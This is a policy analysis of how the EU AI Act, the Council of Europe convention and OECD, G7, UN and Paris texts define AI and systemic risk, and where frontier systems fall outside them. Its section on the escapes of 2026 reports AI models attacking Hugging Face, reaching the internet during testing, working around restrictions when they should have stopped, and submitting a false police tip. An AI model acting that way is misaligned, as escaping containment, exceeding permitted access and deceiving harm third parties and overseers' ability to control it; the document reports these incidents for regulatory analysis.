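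Even the EU's category of systemic risk is open to different readings. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, high-impact capabilities are enough to place a model in the category. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act should be read to require that the model also meet its separate definition of systemic risk, because otherwise a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would be included even if it posed no such risk. The European Commission takes a stricter view of safeguards than the paper does. Lawyers disagree this much about "systemic risk" in one statute, so the term's appearance in several texts is weak evidence of a shared meaning.

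In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions on what a person does with AI still outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by almost four to one. This suggests that regulators outside the EU have not widely adopted the EU's second approach, which defines risk by capability. Definitions of risk are converging on a short list of extreme dangers and on the general idea of proportionate rules, but not on thresholds or categories.

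### The Paris Call

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave governments an opportunity to agree on common terms. It followed a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Its main subject is "frontier models", which it does not define. It also refers to "advanced artificial intelligence" and "AI systems" without explaining how they differ from frontier models.

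The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) takes its vocabulary mostly from summits and voluntary commitments. It cites the G7's Hiroshima process and Evian meeting, a UN Security Council meeting, and the Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It doesn't mention the OECD's definition or the Council of Europe's convention. It also omits the AI Act, although France, Finland and the Netherlands signed the declaration and already have a legal category for the most capable models under EU law.

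The list of signatories makes the scope harder to work out. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies and was open to more. A day later, the Dutch government's list had nine countries, including Japan and the UK, and nine companies. Mistral AI and Cohere are on both lists, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that neither has trained a model large enough to count as a frontier model in California. If the declaration's promises by "developers of frontier models" apply to these two companies, the term must be broader than California's. If they do not, it is unclear what the two companies promised by signing.

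Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Even a precise definition in it would therefore not have covered the two countries that host most frontier developers.

The declaration follows the wider pattern by naming cyberattacks, loss of control and the same four kinds of weapon without setting common limits. It also promises to protect employees who report "systemic risks", but doesn't define that term either. An employee of a French company could look for a definition in the AI Act, but a Canadian employee would not find one in the declaration.

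The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and a standard format for test results. They also want to align how they classify incidents. This work could produce a shared definition, because evaluators cannot compare their coverage until they agree on which models to test. For now, developers have promised to meet safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so each country can still decide which models its standards cover.

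## Where frontier systems fall outside the definitions

A frontier system can meet every definition of AI and still escape the rules that governments wrote for the most capable models. Five test systems help to locate the gaps:

- a model that matches the best in the world, although its developer trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP;
- a frontier model that only its developer's own staff use;
- a frontier model that a company supplies to a defence ministry or an intelligence agency;
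- an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that another firm trains further and runs as an agent;
- a general assistant whose terms forbid hiring decisions, which an employer uses to rank job applicants anyway.

Companies can sometimes influence how the definitions apply to their systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. It sorts the possible tactics by whether a company leaves the AI Act's scope, gains an exemption or moves into a category with lighter obligations. Companies may do any of these in good faith. A lab that keeps a model in-house because it thinks release would be dangerous has the same legal status as one that does so to avoid paperwork.

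### Few gaps in the soft law

Under the OECD's definition, all five are AI systems once someone adds the software needed to run them. The definition does not depend on compute, release or the customer's identity. The OECD's safety principle also covers uses outside a system's intended purpose, so it applies to the employer who ignores the assistant's terms.

The G7 code's opening phrase, "the most advanced AI systems", fits the low-compute, internal and defence models. The code calls for testing before release, and its list of risks includes models copying themselves or training other models, behaviours that a developer would probably see first in its own laboratory. It is less clear whether the phrase fits the open-weight agent, because a model that was among the most advanced at release may no longer be by the time another firm adapts it. The employer is not a developer, so only the G7's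 broader principles apply to it.

UN resolution 78/265 applies to the four civilian cases, and resolution 79/239 applies to a model that an army uses. Resolution 78/265 seems to cover civilian intelligence agencies, because it excludes only the military domain.

This wide coverage places little burden on companies because none of these texts binds them. The gaps that matter are in the AI Act and, once it enters into force, the Council of Europe's convention.

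### A capable model below the compute threshold

The Council of Europe convention has no compute threshold, so it covers the low-compute model as part of any system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under the EU AI Act, the model is general-purpose, so its developer has the ordinary duties for such models. The stricter duties don't apply automatically, because Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities only when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

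Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP is:

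compute needed = 10^25 / 6^t

An earlier estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, puts the improvement at about threefold a year.

| Years later | If efficiency improves sixfold a year | If it improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

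On the faster estimate, after about two and a half years the same capability would need less than 10^23 FLOP, the threshold above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

The later rows are less reliable than the first. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If much of the progress is of this kind, a small developer can't simply divide by six every year.

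The calculation also holds capability constant, while the Act's standard rises as the best models improve. A model that matches the leaders of two years ago is not one of "the most advanced" today. If the current leading model took 10^26 FLOP to train and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a rival would need about 15 months of progress to match it with 10^25 FLOP, and by then the leader would probably have something better. To match today's best model with less than 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to be far more efficient than its competitors or distill a stronger model, whose training compute would not count toward the new model's total.

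If a developer did manage it, the model would still have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a), whatever its compute, and the Commission could also designate it under Article 51(1)(b). The difficulty would be finding the model. According to Uuk's newsletter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk says they call on the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including figures for compute.

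The Commission would also have to decide how close to the best a model must be. At the end of 2025, the ten strongest models on Ho and colleagues' scale were within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so all ten were within roughly four months of the lead. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Article 51 does not settle whether a model that equals the leaders at hacking but lags in most other areas "matches" them.

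A model that is two years behind the frontier but can still help someone make a biological weapon is a harder case. The Commission could designate it only by finding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a leading model. That finding is harder to justify once the dangerous ability has become common, even though the danger has grown.

### Anthropic's compute figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the total includes training after the main run.

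This matters most for laws that use 10^26 as their threshold, such as California's. It does not show that the models fall below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

Anthropic's policy advice suggests that some Claude models fall between the two thresholds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation. He says it may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also thinks that a threshold of 10^26 alone left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. Outsiders can't easily check either statement, because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

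The word "most" matters because Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on backslashN's post. The statement is good evidence that compute is a loose guide to capability at the frontier, but it doesn't show whether the world's most capable model would fall outside California's definition.

A regulator could measure something closer to capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Loss would reflect efficiency gains that compute does not. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to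 write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ considerably in capability.

### A model that never leaves its developer

Some of the most capable models have no outside users. Anthropic's charts accompanying Kaplan's article include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Such models can have large effects without outside users because companies increasingly use AI to build the next models, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges.

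The AI Act's duties for models generally apply only once a model is placed on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release (Article 2(8)) and models that exist solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)). A model that its developer uses only internally therefore seems to fall outside the Act.

Recital 97, a paragraph of the preamble, would exempt a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission infers in its guidelines that using a model in internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU, counts as placing it on the market.

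Suppose a lab uses an unreleased model to screen every request to its public chatbot. The Commission could treat the model as on the market because the chatbot depends on it. The same would apply if the lab used the model to choose among job applicants in Dublin. The argument for treating it as on the market would be much weaker if researchers only used it to suggest experiments.

Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always have to meet the relevant duties. A broad reading of "always" would deny these models the exemption for internal processes, but a recital can only help interpret a law's articles and can't extend them. The recital also repeats the exception in Article 3(63) for models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Until its developer places it on the market, such a model is not legally a "general-purpose AI model", so it can't be one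 with systemic risk.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from an AI safety organisation, makes the fullest case for coverage. It finds four ways to bring internal use within Article 2(1):

- the developer puts a system into service for its own use in the EU;
- the developer makes a system available for business use on the EU market, including in its own business;
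- staff in the EU use the system, which makes their employer a deployer;
- staff in the EU use output from a system that runs elsewhere.

All four readings concern systems, while Article 2(1) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Apollo Research replies that a frontier model in daily use inside a company is normally part of a system with tools and permissions, and that recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer integrates it into a system. This reply is persuasive for a company whose staff in Paris use the model, but less so for a laboratory that keeps the model and all its output in California, because each of the four readings requires a connection with the EU.

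Apollo Research also reads the exclusion for scientific research narrowly. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so the memorandum borrows from EU chemicals law, which describes experiments under controlled conditions and on a laboratory scale. The exclusion would then cover a model built to study how neural networks work, but not one that writes code for next year's commercial release, because that work is aimed at a product. The distinction is sensible, but hard to apply to a company that uses the same model for both purposes. Apollo Research calls the Act's application to internal use an open question.

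Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised more than the law requires. They agree to go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to describe how they have used the model to develop or oversee other models. However, that description goes in a report due when the model reaches the market, so a model kept in-house may never require one. The Code also can't widen the scope of the law it implements. California's law, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

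Whether the Council of Europe's convention covers a model that only employees use depends on whether the model is "available for use", and the convention doesn't specify to whom. If thousands of employees have daily access, it would be odd to call the model unavailable. Even if the model is unavailable, the research exemption doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights.

### The escapes of 2026

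In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that one of its own models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, describes actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

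The October report covers evaluations and internal use together, but the AI Act may treat them differently. Article 2(8) excludes testing of unreleased models. Giving staff a working model is arguably deployment, at least on Apollo Research's reading. In one of the incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia. That model was already on sale, so the exclusion for pre-release testing is unlikely to cover it, although an incident on an American website has little connection with the EU.

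The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office's requests to leading developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

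These questions do not establish that the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes both sides of the dispute from a Euronews article. Barry Scannell, a partner at law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official agreed that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

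The comparison makes sense as policy, but it is a strained reading of the Act, because placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, a definition that fits an accident poorly. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were already debating whether to amend the law.

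The Commission has a better argument if a company later sells the model, because under its guidelines poor containment during testing could then breach the duty to manage systemic risk. But the guidelines are not binding, and this argument would not cover a model that the company never releases. OpenAI may have taken a cautious view of its own position. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act.

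A formal case could test these arguments soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

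### A model for a defence or intelligence agency

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The exclusion can cover a system that a defence ministry or intelligence agency uses to analyse satellite images, even if a company built it by adapting its commercial model.

The clause refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. Having an army as a customer therefore doesn't relieve the company of its duties for the commercial model or let it leave systemic risk out of its assessment. If the company developed the military version from the same pre-training run, the two versions would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines.

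A model that the company trained from the start for a single ministry is a harder case. Read literally, the exclusion still covers only systems, but the Act also preserves member states' powers over national security. If the Commission asked to inspect the model, a government would rely on those powers to refuse, and the Commission would probably not succeed. The company might also argue that it had never placed the model on the market in the ordinary sense, since no one else could buy it.

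The Act would apply if the ministry lent its system to the police to search for a stolen car, although the company might not know about the loan.

Under the Council of Europe's convention, coverage depends more on who the customer is. The convention never covers defence, but each state chooses whether to exempt national security, so the rules could apply to an intelligence agency in one country and not in another. A company's work on a civilian version of the same system is covered in both countries.

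Neither the EU AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention reliably covers a model with only military users. Other international law applies to what an army does with the model, and UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 encourages responsible use, but neither gives an outside regulator the power to test the model before the army uses it.

### An open-weight model that becomes an agent

Suppose a software firm downloads a 70-billion-parameter model that a lab trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm trains it on another trillion tokens of recorded office work and uses it as an agent to pay suppliers' invoices.

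The extra training takes about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission would normally treat the firm as the provider of a new model only if that share reached one-third, so the firm has no duties for the model. The lab that released the weights is exempt from some of its duties if it used a suitable open-source licence.

Several small modifications could together push a model over the threshold for systemic risk. If one firm adds 30% to the lab's compute and a second adds 30% to the new total, the final model has taken about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but neither firm has added enough to become a provider. The Article 51 threshold is based on cumulative compute, so the Commission could reasonably look to the second firm for compliance, even though that firm could not have foreseen this from the rule of thumb for modifications.

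Rules for systems cover the invoice agent more easily. The firm that puts the agent into service under its own name is the provider of an AI system, and it is also the deployer because it uses the agent itself. But its duties depend on how the agent is used. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm has few duties even if the agent can move large sums without approval. The same agent would be high-risk if it assessed people for loans.

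Designation as a model with systemic risk might close the gap for unusually capable agents. The European Commission says, in what it calls preliminary views on agents, that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" when it considers designation. The duties would fall on the model's provider, which is probably still the lab. The lab could reassess the risks and warn users, but it couldn't recall the copy on the software firm's computers or restore safeguards that the firm had removed.

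The agent raises fewer problems under the Council of Europe's convention, which covers a system's life cycle, including both fine-tuning and use. An agent that only pays invoices between companies has little potential to interfere with anyone's rights, but one that decides whether to pay housing benefit has a great deal. If the housing benefit agent acts for a public authority, the convention applies to it in full.

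### An assistant whose terms forbid hiring

An employer subscribes to a general-purpose AI assistant, uploads 200 CVs and asks it to rank them. The provider's terms prohibit using the assistant for hiring decisions, and its advertising is consistent with those terms.

The assistant itself is then not a high-risk system, but an employer who uses it to rank people by their suitability for a job becomes the provider of one under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. The exception for minor tasks does not apply, because such ranking is profiling.

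The employer's legal obligations are clear, but it may be unable to meet them, because the original provider can refuse to help and can update the assistant overnight. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that build systems on them, but an employer with an ordinary subscription has not built one. The European Commission also includes acceptable use policies in that documentation, so the employer would mostly learn that its use of the assistant is not allowed.

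The employer might not know that it has become a provider, because a recruiter could paste the CVs into the assistant without asking anyone. The exclusion for personal use would not apply, since recruitment is professional work, but neither the employer nor a regulator would know about the use unless somebody looked for a record of it. The assistant's provider is best placed to notice, because it can check whether customers follow its terms.

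The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, though an employer that already ranks applicants this way may have longer under the rule for older systems. A public employer, such as a city council, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and send the results to the authorities, but most private employers do not have to do this for recruitment.

The Council of Europe's convention covers a ranking that could discriminate, whatever intended purpose the terms of service state. It applies directly to the council's use of the assistant, but how it applies to a private employer depends on the measures each country chooses.

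### Results for the five systems

The table gives the clause that decides each result. For the Council of Europe's convention, "covered" means a state would have to act once the treaty is in force there.

| Test system | AI Act | What may close the gap | Council of Europe convention | OECD, G7 and UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model below 10^25 FLOP | Ordinary model duties, with no presumption of systemic risk (Article 51(2)) | High-impact capabilities (Article 51(1)(a)) or designation (Article 51(1)(b)) | Covered, whatever the compute (Articles 2 and 3) | Covered |
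| Model used only by its developer | Uncertain (Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63)) | Recital 97; life cycle that starts at pre-training, if the company later sells the model | Exempt if not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights (Article 3(3)) | Covered, including testing before release |
| Model for a defence or intelligence agency | Agency's system excluded if its purpose is exclusively military or security (Article 2(3)) | Model duties, if the company also sells the model commercially | Defence excluded (Article 3(4)); security excluded if the state chooses (Article 3(2)) | Covered; the UN uses resolution 79/239 for military use |
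| Open-weight model retrained as an agent | Firm has duties for the system, but not for the model below the one-third mark | Larger modification, or designation based on autonomy and tools (Annex XIII) | Covered if it could interfere with rights (Article 3(1)) | Covered, but by the G7 code only if still among the most advanced |
| Assistant used for hiring against its terms | Assistant not high-risk, but the employer's use is (Article 6(2) and Annex III) | Employer becomes the provider (Article 25) | Covered (Article 3(1)), with a choice of measures for private employers | Covered, but by the G7's principles and not its code |

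## Why the definitions differ

France, Germany and Italy belong to all five bodies. They have accepted the OECD's definition of an AI system, a G7 code that contains no definitions, UN resolutions that do not define AI, and an EU law with many lists and thresholds. They also took part in the talks on the Council of Europe's convention, which leaves most judgements about risk to each government.

The United States supported two different approaches within two days. On 20 March 2024 the Council of Europe's governments agreed to send the finished convention to its parliamentary assembly for an opinion, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). US officials had helped to negotiate the convention, which contains the OECD's definition of AI. The next day the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a US-led text that does not define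 AI.

Membership alone therefore can't explain the differences. Six other explanations are worth testing against the drafting record: the text's purpose, the body's legal mandate, the text's date, who had to agree to it, national security, and industry pressure.

### The job each text does

If a text's purpose shapes its definitions, texts that impose duties should define more terms than texts that state principles. The AI Act fits this prediction because it lists uses and sets a compute threshold, and the OECD, G7 and UN texts fit it because they do neither. The convention seems to be an exception, since it will bind its parties but defines only one term. But it binds governments, which can write more exact rules into national law, while the AI Act binds companies, which need to know which rules apply to them before they sell a product.

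The EU's conduct is the best evidence for this explanation. The European Commission negotiated the convention while EU lawmakers were still writing the AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the talks partly from interviews. EU officials knew that complying with the Act would also satisfy the convention, so they accepted a less prescriptive treaty in the hope that more countries would join. They would have had much less reason to accept it if the treaty had been their only law on AI.

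The OECD's recommendation, the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act define an AI system in very similar terms, which their different purposes don't explain. A statute with fines needs a clearer definition of what it covers than a recommendation does. The EU used the OECD's wording anyway, and a bank that scores borrowers with logistic regression still can't be certain that the Act applies.

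### The legal mandate

Each body largely looks for risk in its own field. The AI Act is based mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support its single market. This helps explain why the Act borrows so much from product law. The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its convention covers AI that could interfere with them.

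But mandates can be interpreted broadly. When the European Commission proposed that the EU join the convention, it relied on Article 114 again, arguing that the treaty's aims and scope largely matched the Act's. Since this single-market power can support joining a human rights treaty, it doesn't force lawmakers to define risk narrowly. The UN's mandate also doesn't explain its separate resolutions on civilian and military AI, because the General Assembly can discuss both.

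The EU's mandate helps explain one of the largest gaps in the Act. Most duties for models start when a company places a model on the market, a natural starting point for a law about trade in goods. A law written mainly for public safety might have started them when training began, which would have covered models that developers never release.

### When the text was written

If timing were decisive, texts written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have no category for general-purpose models, and later texts would have one. The AI Act is a good test because lawmakers worked on it before and after the release.

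The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems by their intended purpose and had no category for general-purpose AI, which made it hard to apply to products whose developers had no particular use in mind. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chair of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, suggested a solution that favoured developers. Under it, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself give it an intended purpose, and a customer who put the system to a high-risk use would take on the duties.

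France took over the chair in January 2022 and proposed giving developers more responsibility. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022. Under that position, developers of general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements, unless they had excluded all such uses in good faith. The Commission would work out the details later.

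EU governments agreed on their draft of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had included general-purpose AI before most people had heard of the chatbot, but they treated its risks as arising from how it was used.

In June 2023, the European Parliament changed what the rules covered. Its version applied to "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks and document their models regardless of how customers used them. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

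In the autumn, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council discussed stricter duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate applications, and model developers to follow codes of conduct instead. France had a prominent developer to consider, Mistral AI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The Parliament insisted on binding rules.

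The Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It combined the Council's term "general-purpose" with the Parliament's focus on models. All developers of such models would have some duties, and those whose models posed systemic risk would have more. The deal kept codes of practice as a way to show compliance. The negotiators set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, which only a few models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, were then thought to exceed.

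This history supports part of the timing explanation. The EU's final rules on general-purpose AI differ greatly from those that governments had agreed days after ChatGPT's release, although the topic was already on the EU's agenda before then. The G7 code of October 2023 also fits the explanation, since it names foundation models, unlike the OECD's 2019 principles.

Timing can't explain why the later texts differ. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, the Council of Europe's governments sent their finished treaty for an opinion a week later, and the UN adopted its resolution the day after that. Yet only the AI Act has a category for general-purpose models.

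### Who had to agree

The size and variety of a group seem to explain only some of the differences. Larger and more varied groups should produce vaguer definitions, because each extra government can object to something, and the UN fits this pattern well. But the G7's seven allied countries left their main term undefined, while the OECD's 38 members agreed on a fairly exact sentence. The G7 wrote its code in about five months, which may have mattered more than the size of the group.

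The drafts of the Council of Europe's convention show more directly what each compromise changed. The chair of the negotiating committee proposed the first, the *Zero Draft* (2022), in June. The *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) followed in January, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in July, and another draft in December.

| Draft | AI system | Private companies | Security and defence |
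|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | A "machine-based system" that informs or generates outputs such as predictions | Covered like public bodies | Defence excluded; states may restrict some procedural rights for national security |
| January 2023 | An "algorithmic system" that performs functions associated with human intelligence | Covered like public bodies | Defence excluded |
| July 2023 | An "algorithmic system" that generates content, or assists or replaces human decisions | Covered, but no longer mentioned | No exclusion from scope; some exceptions to the treaty's principles |
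| December 2023 | The OECD's revised definition | Three competing options | Four options on national security; a proposed exclusion for defence |
| March 2024 | Same as December | Each party must address the risks and declare how | National security optional; defence excluded |

The first draft was much closer to the EU's approach than the final treaty is. It would have banned some uses, including social scoring for access to essential services and public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions. The January 2023 draft no longer included these bans. According to the Council of Europe's meeting notes (2023), that draft reflected comments from all delegations, including observers such as the United States.

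The two "algorithmic" definitions both covered computational methods "derived from statistics", so the bank's loan formula, a logistic regression that helps staff decide on loans, would clearly have been AI. The July version might also have covered a manager's spreadsheet of average sales, which is a good reason to look for a narrower definition.

The OECD revised its definition of AI in November 2023, and the Council of Europe's draft treaty of 18 December already had almost the same wording, which didn't change again. Governments found it harder to agree on whose AI the treaty should cover, and the same draft still had three versions of the clause on private companies.

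According to Hoxtell, the United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the president had little power to regulate companies without one. US negotiators wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover other companies only in countries that chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the UK supported the US position. The EU wanted the treaty to cover these companies unless a country opted out.

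The talks stalled at a meeting in January 2024, and the United States and its allies threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The final clause lets each party choose how to deal with companies but, at the Commission's insistence, requires it to declare its choice.

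Even a party that takes the looser option must address the risks from companies, so Hoxtell goes slightly too far in describing the outcome as a victory for the opt-in. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, still called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full.

Only the Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote, but the United States influenced the outcome because the others wanted its signature. It signed in September 2024 but had not ratified the treaty by October 2026, so the treaty did not yet bind it, despite the concession.

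### National security interests

Governments with large armies and intelligence services are likely to exempt security uses from AI rules, especially binding ones. The AI Act and the convention both contain such exemptions, while the non-binding OECD and G7 texts do not. Resolution 78/265 is an exception because it excludes military AI although it isn't binding.

Hoxtell reports that the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security during the convention talks. Any country may eventually join, and US officials did not want a government that abused human rights, such as China's, to join while exempting its security services.

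The EU could not agree to this. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but not national security. Member states objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security each state's own responsibility, and they won a wider exclusion. They then gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on national security in the convention talks. In 2025 the Commission proposed taking no position on the subject at future meetings of the convention's parties.

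National security interests shaped the exclusions through the division of powers inside the EU, against the wishes of the United States, the country with the largest military. The account of the US position warrants some caution because it rests on interviews, and people involved in a negotiation may remember their own side as the more principled one. The December draft does not attribute its options to any government.

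The exclusion's wording became looser in the last months. Three of the four December options covered only "essential" national security interests and applied "if" the activities complied with international law. The final clause drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". An intelligence service that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption under any of those three options, but it is less clear whether it would under the final text. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with securing the reference to international law. Since all four December options already contained one, the groups may have preserved it in a weaker form.

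None of this affected the definition of an AI system. An army's targeting software is AI under both the Act and the convention, even though neither applies to it.

### Industry and competitiveness

If industry pressure influences the definitions, we would expect them to narrow where companies would otherwise face high costs. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act are the clearest example.

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU law. The first round of talks between the Parliament and the Council failed (Böcker and Strehlau, *Provisional Agreement on the AI Omnibus*, 2026). In the second, they argued into the night about AI in industrial products. The negotiators emerged with a deal at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May 2026 (Table.Media, *AI Omnibus*, 2026).

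The law firm Linklaters explains that supporters of lighter rules wanted to build on Europe's strength in applying AI rather than developing the underlying models. Machinery makers gained most, because their products will fall under the AI requirements in the EU's machinery law instead of the Act's. Negotiators also considered exempting medical devices and toys but kept them under the Act.

The new definition of a "safety component" came out of the same talks. The old one covered any component that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure endangered people or property, without explaining what a safety function was. A manufacturer whose packing machine used AI to adjust its speed might have worried that this counted as a safety function simply because safety law covers the machine. Under the new text, the provider's intention determines whether a component qualifies, and according to the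 preamble, being part of a regulated product is not enough.

The European Union justified the change mainly by the need for clarity and the risk that the old wording would make too many systems high-risk. Elsewhere in the same regulation, it cites competitiveness and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The regulation does not record who asked for the new definition. The European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the definition among the changes to the Commission's proposal. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

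According to Euronews (2026), opinions differ on whether the amendments are a sensible correction or "quiet deregulation". "Correction" seems the fairer description of the change to the definition, because a component whose failure could injure someone is still a safety component, whatever its provider intended. The 16-month delay for high-risk uses such as recruitment is a much larger concession, because it applies to dangerous and harmless systems alike.

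Industry pressure doesn't explain everything in the package. The same amendments banned AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, which adds duties for companies that sell image generators. When three of the EU's largest countries opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, they got a code of practice, but the binding rules stayed.

The effect of lobbying on the convention is harder to judge. SIIA, a US software industry association, joined two other technology groups in urging Secretary of State Antony Blinken not to support binding requirements for companies. The final text was largely in line with their request, but the US government already had legal reasons for taking the same position. Companies at the talks also asked for a narrow definition in line with the OECD's. Hoxtell found that these companies said little, because most governments already agreed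 with them, and that fewer attended after July 2023.

### Deliberate differences and accidents

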